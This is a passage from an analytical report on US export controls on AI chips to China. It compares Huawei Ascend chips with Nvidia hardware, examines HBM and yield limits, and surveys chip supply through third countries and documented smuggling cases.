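Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were common in specialised supercomputers, had a weight of 0.9, and all other processors had a weight of 0.3. BIS set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which is 2.5 trillion unweighted operations per second for a computer with ordinary processors. BIS said this level recognised foreign availability, because Chinese clusters of ordinary machines were already on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Governments later raised this limit too, including after international meetings in 2009 and 2015.

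The formula suited nuclear and weather simulations, but it would have missed modern AI chips because it counted only 64-bit operations. Nvidia's B300 does only 1.2 trillion of these per second, so with the formula's lower weight of 0.3 it would score 0.36, less than half the 2006 limit. TPP, BIS's measure for AI chips, again counts operations on shorter numbers.

### The 2015 refusal and China's own processors

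The supercomputer Tianhe-2 is a better test of substitution, because the United States withheld the processors themselves. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built the machine from Intel's Xeon processors and Xeon Phis, add-on chips for parallel arithmetic. It led the TOP500 from June 2013 (Lobner, 2016).

On February 18, 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules. The bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) justified the listings on the grounds that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine were believed to be used in "nuclear explosive activities". BIS said it would review licence applications case by case. In April, Intel confirmed that the US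 government had refused it a licence to supply chips for Chinese supercomputers. The refusal stopped a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2.

In June 2016, sixteen months after the listing, a new Chinese machine called Sunway TaihuLight took first place in the TOP500 ranking. TOP500 (2016) described its processors as entirely "designed and made in China". NUDT's upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared in the June 2018 ranking with Chinese Matrix-2000 accelerators in place of the Xeon Phis.

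| | Tianhe-2 | Sunway TaihuLight | Tianhe-2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2013 | June 2016 | June 2018 |
| Theoretical peak (petaflops) | 55 | 125 | 101 |
| Measured speed (petaflops) | 34 | 93 | 61 |
| Processors | Intel Xeon and Xeon Phi | Chinese SW26010 | Intel Xeon and Chinese Matrix-2000 |

A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic. The measured speeds come from Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of equations. TaihuLight was also more efficient, drawing 15.3 megawatts compared with 17.8 for Tianhe-2 (Shepard, 2016, *World’s Fastest Supercomputer is Energy Efficient*).

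The dates for TaihuLight don't support the common account that the American refusal led China to build its own chips. TaihuLight's developer, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering & Technology, was separate from NUDT. According to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (2016), the centre had already built a supercomputer called BlueLight in 2011. BlueLight used the SW1600, a third-generation Chinese processor that reached about 140 billion operations per second. The centre then spent five years, most of them before the refusal, developing TaihuLight's chip, the SW26010, which reaches about 3 trillion.

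The refusal had a clearer effect on NUDT. NUDT presented its accelerator design in July 2015, so it had probably started work before the refusal too. But the upgraded machine entered the ranking more than three years after Intel confirmed the refusal, and it still used Intel chips as its main processors. The refusal delayed NUDT by perhaps two or three years, but China had a faster supercomputer the year after the refusal.

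Linpack also overstates TaihuLight's overall performance, because the machine's memory was slow for its arithmetic speed. On HPCG, a test that moves much more data per calculation, it reached about 0.37 petaflops in 2016, compared with 0.58 for Tianhe-2. TaihuLight was a good substitute for some work, but not for work that required moving a lot of data.

BIS later restricted exports to the organisations that made the substitutes. In 2019 it added the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology to its Entity List. CIO's *China builds world's fastest supercomputer without U.S. chips* credits the institute with TaihuLight's processors, and BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) states that it is owned by a research institute of the Chinese military. In April 2021 BIS added the processor company Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and a chip design centre in Shanghai, along with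 four more supercomputing centres (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

### Do such gaps last?

Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude from history that the gap in AI chips is unlikely to last long. Their main precedent is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery and know-how during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. They add that controls give the restricted country a strong incentive to develop alternatives, and that the leading country does better to invest in research than to rely on restrictions.

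Even in their example, the technology spread slowly. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, but Samuel Slater, who had memorised the design in England, didn't get a version working in Rhode Island until 1790. The ban wasn't the only cause of the delay, but even a few years' lead would matter a great deal in AI.

TaihuLight is weak evidence that China can replace AI chips, because it needed only 40,960 processors. About fifteen times as many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. For a single prestigious machine, a government can accept a factory whose chips are mostly defective. Suppose a wafer, the silicon disc on which factories make chips, has room for 65 large chips and only a fifth of them work. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month could make TaihuLight's processors in about ten days. The same factory would need almost two years to make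 3 million working chips, roughly the number of weaker Nvidia cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered in 2026.

The number of substitute chips needed to defeat a limit depends on the limit's purpose. In 2015 the United States was worried about nuclear weapons research, for which one fast machine can be very useful. The legal test also considers only whether the foreign supply meets a country's military needs. Developing and running AI models for a whole economy takes far more chips, so a Chinese factory that makes enough to defeat a limit aimed at weapons laboratories could still have little effect on one aimed at AI.

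The gap can also last even if China eventually replaces every chip it can't buy. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.43 years, so if a competitor always needs three years to match Nvidia's latest chip, Nvidia will by then have one about 4.3 times as fast. Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027, which doesn't fit well with the gap closing soon.

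The United States now also restricts the machines that make advanced chips. BIS limited their sale to China in the October 2022 rule that introduced the AI chip thresholds, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019. Slater could rebuild a spinning frame from memory with local craftsmen, but nobody could rebuild a lithography machine that way, because it depends on thousands of specialised parts. China could still develop its own machines, and the restrictions give Chinese toolmakers customers they might otherwise have lost to foreign companies.

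Another Cold War precedent is more favourable to controls. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee that could block a member's exports. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that its effect became clear when the bloc collapsed and outsiders saw the "woeful state" of its technology. Central planning probably explains much of that backwardness, so it is hard to know how much CoCom contributed. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can't block a member's sales. But the United States needs only a few governments' cooperation to restrict advanced chipmaking equipment, because most leading suppliers are American, Japanese or Dutch.

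## Can Chinese chips replace the ones withheld?

China built its fastest supercomputer of 2016 with about 41,000 of its own processors, but AI developers need millions of chips, and faster ones every few years. Huawei supplies most of the Chinese chips. Its Ascend chips have higher arithmetic speeds than the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell to China before 2026. The fastest Ascend is rated at about three-quarters of the H200's speed, and none is close to the B300. Huawei also can't make enough Ascends to meet Chinese demand.

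### Chip for chip

Huawei's best chip of 2025 was the Ascend 910C. In 2026 it added the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same arithmetic circuits but different memory. The 950PR is meant for reading prompts, the part of inference that needs the most arithmetic. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for generating answers and for training. Throughput is in trillions of dense operations per second.

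| | H20 | H200 | B300 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 (PR / DT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 148 | 989 | 2,250 | about 750 | about 500 |
| 8-bit | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 | about 1,500 (INT8 only) | 1,000 |
| 4-bit | none | none | 14,000 | none | 2,000 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,830 | 56,000 | about 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 141 | 288 | 128 | 128 / 96 or 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 | 3,200 | 1,600 / 4,000 |
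| Power per chip in a full system (watts) | 980 | 1,280 | 1,890 | 1,430 | about 600 (DT) |

These are the makers' advertised specifications, except for power. The figures for the 950 come from Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei, except the 16-bit speed, which is an estimate based on the assumption that speed halves when numbers are twice as long. The 910C's speed is calculated from IFP's statement that the H200 is about 32% faster.

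The power figures for the Ascends are estimates based on Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026). He estimates that 42 Huawei systems with 384 910Cs each together draw about 23 megawatts. He also estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300 but generates tokens only a third as fast, so it should draw about a third of the power.

Both Ascends exceed the TPP of 4,800 at which BIS requires a licence for American chips. For someone who could otherwise buy only H20s, either would be much faster at arithmetic. But the 950PR is worse at generating text because its memory is less than half as fast as the H20's.

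The newer 950 has a third less TPP than the 910C. McGuire thinks this could mean that Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips. But the 950 has circuits for FP8, which the 910C lacks. A developer who trains in FP8 gets 1,000 trillion operations per second from a 950, a third more than the 750 trillion a 910C performs in BF16.

Other Chinese chips are weaker. McGuire puts the Siyuan 590, the best chip from Huawei's competitor Cambricon, at 80% of the A100's performance, which would be a TPP of about 4,000.

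The gap between the two chips is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

### Performance in use

Measured results are scarcer than specifications. According to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100 on inference. Its TPP is 76% of the H100's, so it performed well below what its specifications suggest. The 910C's memory is nearly as fast as the H100's, which should have helped it on inference.

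Some of the shortfall comes from software. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, to be years behind. Operators who use vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, need a separate plugin for Ascend chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) notes that this plugin replaces large parts of vLLM and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips. Huawei changed the hardware in the 950 to make programming easier. Unlike earlier Ascend chips, the 950 can run CUDA-style code.

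By late 2026, DeepSeek was running a large commercial service on Ascend 950s. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens per second. That is fast, but DeepSeek had already stored the results for most of the text in the prompts, which shortens the wait for the first token. The figures also don't include the number of users each chip served, so they can't be used to compare the cost of the service with its cost on Nvidia chips.

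The Chinese company MiniMax goes further, saying that its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, as many as rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). This compares different models, so M4's design, rather than the chip, could explain the result. For instance, M4 needs less HBM because it moves part of its KV cache (the stored data about earlier tokens) to ordinary solid-state drives. Software matters just as much. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same GB300 system generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

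Cunningham's estimates are more cautious. He calculates that one GB300 does the inference work of 2.9 to 3.3 950DTs, and the training work of eight to ten 910Cs or 950DTs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that four Huawei chips equal one from Nvidia. Cunningham considers this ratio reasonable for inference but far too favourable to Huawei for training.

### Joining many weaker chips

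Huawei tries to compensate for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks to work almost like one large machine. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 B300s in one rack. At peak, Huawei's system does about 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations per second, and it has more than twice as much memory.

Nvidia can link the chips within its rack with copper cables, which carry data fast enough only over short distances. Huawei's CloudMatrix spans 16 racks, so it needs optical links, with a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. Patel, Nishball and Xie (*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, 2025) count 14 transceivers per chip, or about 5,400 per system, and each one uses power and can fail. They also found that Nvidia's GB200 system does 2.6 times as many operations per watt as CloudMatrix.

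Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 910Cs running at 30% of their peak speed would take about 4 million chip-hours and 5.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity. On B300s at 35%, it would take 1.2 million chip-hours and 2.2 gigawatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $360,000, a small part of the cost of such a run. Developers can afford that, but the local grid must be able to supply the power.

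Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't give every pair of that many chips a full-speed connection. The system connects 64 chips in a rack, then 16 racks in a pod, then eight pods. Each chip can send 1,000 GB/s into the network, slightly more than a B300, but data for a distant chip has to pass through links that many other chips share.

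This design can suit mixture-of-experts models, because developers can spread the experts over many chips and keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. In other models, distant chips may have to exchange data more often. Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between distant parts of the system, so outsiders can't tell how much this would slow the system down.

Huawei also has a short supply of the chips these systems need. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full-size SuperPoDs.

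### Dies and yields

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes the arithmetic dies for the 950. It can't buy the lithography machines that TSMC uses for its best chips, so it uses older machines and prints fine patterns in several passes. This is slower and leaves more room for error. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay about that far behind until 2030.

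Defects explain why Huawei made the 950 smaller than the 910C. If defects occur at random, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 665 mm², which would have a yield of 18%, and its 950 has two of about 400 mm², which would have a yield of 35%. Huawei would use about 7,500 mm² of silicon for each working 910C and about 2,300 mm² for each working 950. A wafer of 950s would therefore produce 3.3 times as many working chips as a wafer of 910Cs, and 2.2 times as much total TPP. So the decline in TPP per chip that McGuire points to could be a sensible response to poor yields.

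The 70% is only an assumption, and a factory doesn't have to throw away every faulty die. Shan and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis tested a 950PR and found many versions of the chip, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only a fraction of the dies and HBM stacks meet the target specification, they explain in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). Huawei pairs the weaker dies with weaker memory and sells them as lesser versions. Multiplying the number of 950s by the advertised TPP therefore overstates Huawei's output.

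Many 910Cs aren't fully Chinese. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers through another company, Sophgo, and a 910C that analysts took apart also had South Korean memory. So the 910C is partly evidence of what Huawei could get from abroad.

### High-bandwidth memory

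HBM limits Chinese chip production even more than dies do. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks in the months before the US limits on HBM took effect, and each 910C needs eight. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) already identified HBM as the bottleneck. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The next table gives Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's chip production in 2026. The last column shows how many H100s would have the same total arithmetic speed.

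| Chip | Number | Memory | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Only the third row shows what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM, and it accounts for about a seventh of the total computing power. That row agrees well with an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast, reported in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, that the leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, would produce enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The figures for smuggled memory are much less certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unusual revenue at two distributors and calls them speculative.

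The 750,000 950PR chips let Huawei get around the shortage. Their memory is probably closer to the kind used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei can therefore sell many more chips, but the 950PR is poorly suited to generating text.

HBM should become less of a constraint as CXMT expands. Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two parts:

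ratio of computing power = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

By this estimate, Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 (73 times the HBM × 2.7 times the arithmetic per gigabyte) and about 100 times in 2028 (11 × 9). The ratio only roughly halves, even though China will have far more HBM by then, because Nvidia's chips will do far more arithmetic for each gigabyte. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

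### Estimates of the gap

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips for 2026, including those with foreign memory, equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's equal 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at most.

McGuire made a similar forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. His median assumption for Huawei's production was in line with the higher public estimates, and his high assumption was twice that.

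| Year | Huawei's chips (median / high) | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's (median / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.4 / 0.8 million | 4.5 million | under 3% / 5% |
| 2026 | 1 / 2 million | 6.75 million | 2% / 4% |
| 2027 | 2 / 4 million | 10.1 million | 1% / 2% |

Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches the assumption McGuire had called aggressive. Its estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between his median and aggressive figures. McGuire's median case was therefore too low, but his conclusion still holds because Nvidia's lead is so large. He calculates that even if Huawei's production grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would be less than half of Nvidia's.

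IFP forecasts a 21- to 49-fold US lead in computing power from chips made in 2026, comparing countries rather than companies. The lower figure is based on the FP8 speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B300), and the higher one on their FP4 speed.

A B300 runs FP4 about three times as fast as FP8, so IFP counts each B300 three times as heavily in the FP4 case. It gives Chinese chips no such increase, because it assumes they can't calculate in FP4. The ratio rises by a factor of 2.3 rather than 3 because some of the American computing power comes from older or different chips without this speedup.

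The lower figure is the better guide to training. When IFP published its forecast, it knew of no leading company that trained large models in FP4, and later trials still needed higher-precision formats for part of the work. The higher figure is also out of date because the Ascend 950 does have FP4 circuits, which are twice as fast as its FP8 circuits. With Epoch AI's mix of chips, counting FP4 would increase China's total by about 60% and reduce the figure from 49 to roughly 30.

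These estimates are all incomplete, because Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker and Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States. Cunningham reports that Cambricon shipped about 142,000 AI chips in 2025. If all of them were Siyuan 590s, they would equal about 36,000 H100s. Developers can use such chips for separate experiments and for inference, but can't easily combine them with Ascends in one training run because the two use different software, links and number formats.

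Epoch AI expects the total memory bandwidth of the chips Huawei makes using only Chinese HBM to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, while their total arithmetic performance stays around 1% of Nvidia's. Inference depends more on memory bandwidth than training does, so Huawei is likely to narrow the gap with Nvidia in inference first.

### Training on Ascend chips

Huawei's Pangu models were early tests of whether its Ascend chips can handle large training runs. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a 718-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers simulated around 10,000 possible designs and chose one that suited the hardware. They raised utilisation from 18.9% to 30% and report that the model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1.

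The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed, it would have taken 117 days to process the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model of similar size and design. DeepSeek took 54 days with 2,048 H800s, so each H800 processed tokens about six times as fast as each Ascend. The Ascends were from the 910B generation, which has one die per chip compared with two in the 910C, and they had no FP8 circuits.

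A much larger run followed in 2026. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Meituan didn't name the chips but said they had less memory than an H800. Cunningham concludes that they were probably 910Bs, which have 64 gigabytes, and estimates that the run took about 33 days.

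Cunningham finds Meituan's account plausible and consistent, though Meituan didn't publish the utilisation or failure rate. He places LongCat at the level of smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. LongCat shows that a developer can pretrain a very large model on Chinese chips, but Meituan needed tens of thousands of them to reach a level well below the best models.

Other attempts have failed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

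In June 2026, a team that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 910Cs. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, the team used at least 1,000 chips. The team updated all the model's parameters, which takes far more memory and communication between chips than updating a small share of them.

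*SLAI T-Rex*, the technical report on this work, shows that with standard software, utilisation was only 11.7% and the chips spent 52% of their working time exchanging data. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the matrix circuits more than 90% busy. The attention step, which picks out relevant parts of a long text, took about a quarter of the remaining time, mostly to fetch scattered data.

The engineers changed how they divided the model among the chips and rewrote the slowest programs, partly with the help of an AI agent. Utilisation rose to 34.2%, or about 257 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek's H800s each reached about 386 trillion when training V3. With enough software work, a 910C can therefore do about two-thirds as much as an H800.

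The team trained the model on more text about operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) and then on 10,000 worked examples. This is much less demanding than pretraining, and it didn't include reinforcement learning. The model's average score on tests in this field rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

DeepSeek's next model, V5, could be a harder test of Chinese chips. On November 3, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily cited several industry sources who said that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip.

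Other reports fit this plan. Liang told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) reports an order for 160,000 950DTs, worth about $2.56 billion, for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would be half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

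If DeepSeek gets all these chips, it could do about 0.75 to 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a 90-day training run, 8 to 14 times as many as V4-Pro took. This assumes that the chips run at 30% of their 16-bit peak and lose 25% to 60% of their time to failures and restarts, the range Cunningham uses for large Ascend clusters. No company is known to have kept so many Ascends working on one model, and DeepSeek would also need the cluster for experiments and perhaps for serving users.

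### Do American sales slow Chinese chipmaking?

Nvidia has long argued that blocking chip sales to China helps Huawei. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese chipmakers more energy and government support. On this view, every Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead. The company's payments fund better Huawei chips, and its engineers improve Huawei's software. If Nvidia could sell freely, Chinese developers would keep writing for CUDA, and Nvidia would earn money for its own research. McGuire writes that concern about Huawei's rise was part of the reason the Trump administration approved H200 sales.

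Critics reply that Huawei's problem is supply. IFP argues that because Chinese factories can't meet demand, each imported chip adds to China's total instead of replacing an Ascend. It also expects Beijing to keep subsidising Chinese chipmakers and steering orders to them, whatever the United States sells. McGuire estimates that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. IFP adds that when memory and factory capacity are short, making H200s for China leaves less of both to make newer chips for American customers.

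For the next year or two, the production figures support the critics. Huawei is short of HBM, and having more customers wouldn't increase its supply. This could change towards the end of the decade if CXMT expands as planned. Huawei might then have chips to spare, and competition from Nvidia could reduce its sales.

Nvidia's argument is stronger for software, which doesn't depend on HBM. Epoch AI describes how Huawei could improve CANN as Chinese developers run demanding models on Ascends, discover what slows them down and report it. This has begun, with DeepSeek releasing Ascend versions of several of its main programming tools on September 30, 2026. DeepSeek is also helping to design future Ascends, according to two people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. If Chinese developers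 had all the Nvidia chips they wanted, they would have less reason to do this work. But DeepSeek hasn't abandoned Nvidia, since the inference code it released in December also runs on Blackwell chips.

Both sides assume that Beijing would let the chips in, but in 2025 Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and of the RTX 6000D, another reduced Nvidia chip. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips, because China was so short of computing power. The United States then offered a better chip, the H200, and Beijing held back most of those. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

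Chinese officials may still be bargaining, this time for Blackwell chips. A simpler explanation is that they agree with Nvidia about the effect of its sales and are willing to accept a shortage now so that Huawei gains customers. In that case, American permission to sell does little to slow Chinese chipmaking or to add to China's computing power.

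## Can third countries supply or rent out comparable hardware?

Chinese factories can't make enough good chips, so Chinese developers also look abroad. Companies in third countries could sell them chips of their own design, pass on American chips, or rent out American chips over a network. US law rules out almost all foreign designs. But smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and renting was generally legal until November 2026.

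### The foreign direct product rule

Suppose a South Korean company designs an AI chip, pays Samsung to make it in South Korea and sells it to a buyer in Beijing. No American company takes part. Under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which BIS introduced in October 2022, the sale still needs an American licence if the chip exceeds the TPP or density thresholds and its makers relied on certain American technology. Designing the chip with American software counts, and so does making it with machines that are products of American technology.

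Nearly every advanced chip meets the second condition several times over:

| Step | Main suppliers | American element |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA grew out of an American company |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | Machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego |
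| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | The same American machines |

Any one of these links can bring a chip under US law, so a company that wanted to avoid US controls would have to replace all of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same principle to HBM in its December 2024 rule, so South Korean memory makers need an American licence to sell it to China.

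The rule works because foreign companies need their American suppliers. After the United States applied a version of it to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei that September. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid a $300 million penalty for selling drives to Huawei without a licence.

Some foreign designs are powerful enough to fall under the export limits. The South Korean startup Rebellions advertises about 2,000 trillion FP8 operations per second for its Rebel-Quad, which gives a TPP of about 16,000. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s, so on paper it nearly matches the H200. Samsung makes it, so the direct product rule applies. RNGD, a smaller chip from the South Korean company FuriosaAI, has a TPP of 4,096, below the main threshold of 4,800. But its die measures about 653 mm², which gives it a performance density of 6.3, above the 5.92 threshold for the stricter licence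 category.

US export controls legally cover even Huawei's Ascend chips, because SMIC makes them partly on American machines. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone who used Ascend 910-series chips without its permission risked penalties, but it has little power to enforce this inside China. In practice, Chinese chips are therefore the only comparable ones outside American control, and Huawei can't make enough of them to meet demand in China alone.

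### Russia and Iran

Russia had chip designers before 2022 but no factory that could make their best chips. TSMC made the Elbrus and Baikal processors but stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine. Mikron, Russia's leading chipmaker, can produce features of 65 nanometres at best, a level Intel reached around 2006. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and one of its main AI developers. Its head, German Gref, said in 2023 that GPUs were the hardest hardware to replace.

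Russian companies still had the Nvidia chips they had bought earlier. The search company Yandex had built three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 A100s, and Sberbank had one with about 800. Together, these chips have the 16-bit throughput of about 1,450 H100s, which is less than a large American company might install in a week.

Sberbank nevertheless published a model with 702 billion parameters in November 2025. It uses 36 billion of them for each token and follows the design of DeepSeek-V3. If Sberbank trained it on as much text as V3, the run took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 35% utilisation, Sberbank's 800 A100s would have needed 14 months, so the company probably had other chips. All four old supercomputers combined could have finished the run in about 75 days. A few thousand chips are therefore enough to train one model of that size, but not to run many experiments or serve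 many users.

Newer chips have reached Russia through traders. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, from customs data, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months for about $300 million. That type of server holds eight high-end chips from Nvidia or AMD. If all the servers contained H100s, the company sent Russia about six times the computing power of the four old machines.

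Russian developers also save computing power by starting from Chinese models. Yandex built one of its 2025 models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, and T-Bank, a Russian online bank, has built its models on Qwen too. Neither company had to import chips to repeat the pretraining Alibaba had already done. Chip limits don't prevent this as long as Chinese companies publish their weights.

Iran has less access to computing power because it has no advanced chip factory and the American trade embargo also stops US cloud companies from serving it. Much of the published Iranian work adapts foreign models on a small scale. For example, University of Tehran researchers built PersianMind, released in 2024, by further training Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nearly 2 billion tokens of Persian text. By the six-operations rule, that training takes 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H200 could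 do in under three days.

Embargoed parts still reach restricted countries. In 2007 an Iranian research centre announced a supercomputer with 216 AMD processor cores, although AMD had not authorised any shipments to Iran. A few hundred parts are easy to hide among ordinary trade, but a training cluster is harder because it needs thousands of matching chips, spare parts and software support from the manufacturer.

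China could in principle supply Russia and Iran. No large sale of Huawei's Ascend chips to either country appears to have become public, and Huawei has little reason to seek one while its Chinese customers are waiting for chips. In 2025 it reportedly offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only a few thousand older Ascends. If Chinese production grows faster than Chinese demand later in the decade, Russia and Iran would be obvious customers, since they can't legally buy the American alternative.

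### Chips smuggled into China

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, is among the best-documented suspected smuggling cases. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all the rest. It told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

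In another case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm in that case reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion. Grunewald points out that running them would take more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred. The Information, citing two people, reported a larger operation in which a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned chips into China. Some of these chips may also be counted in Megaspeed's total. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under American licences.

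Counting known cases misses undetected smuggling, so analysts have tried to estimate the total in other ways. In 2025 Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

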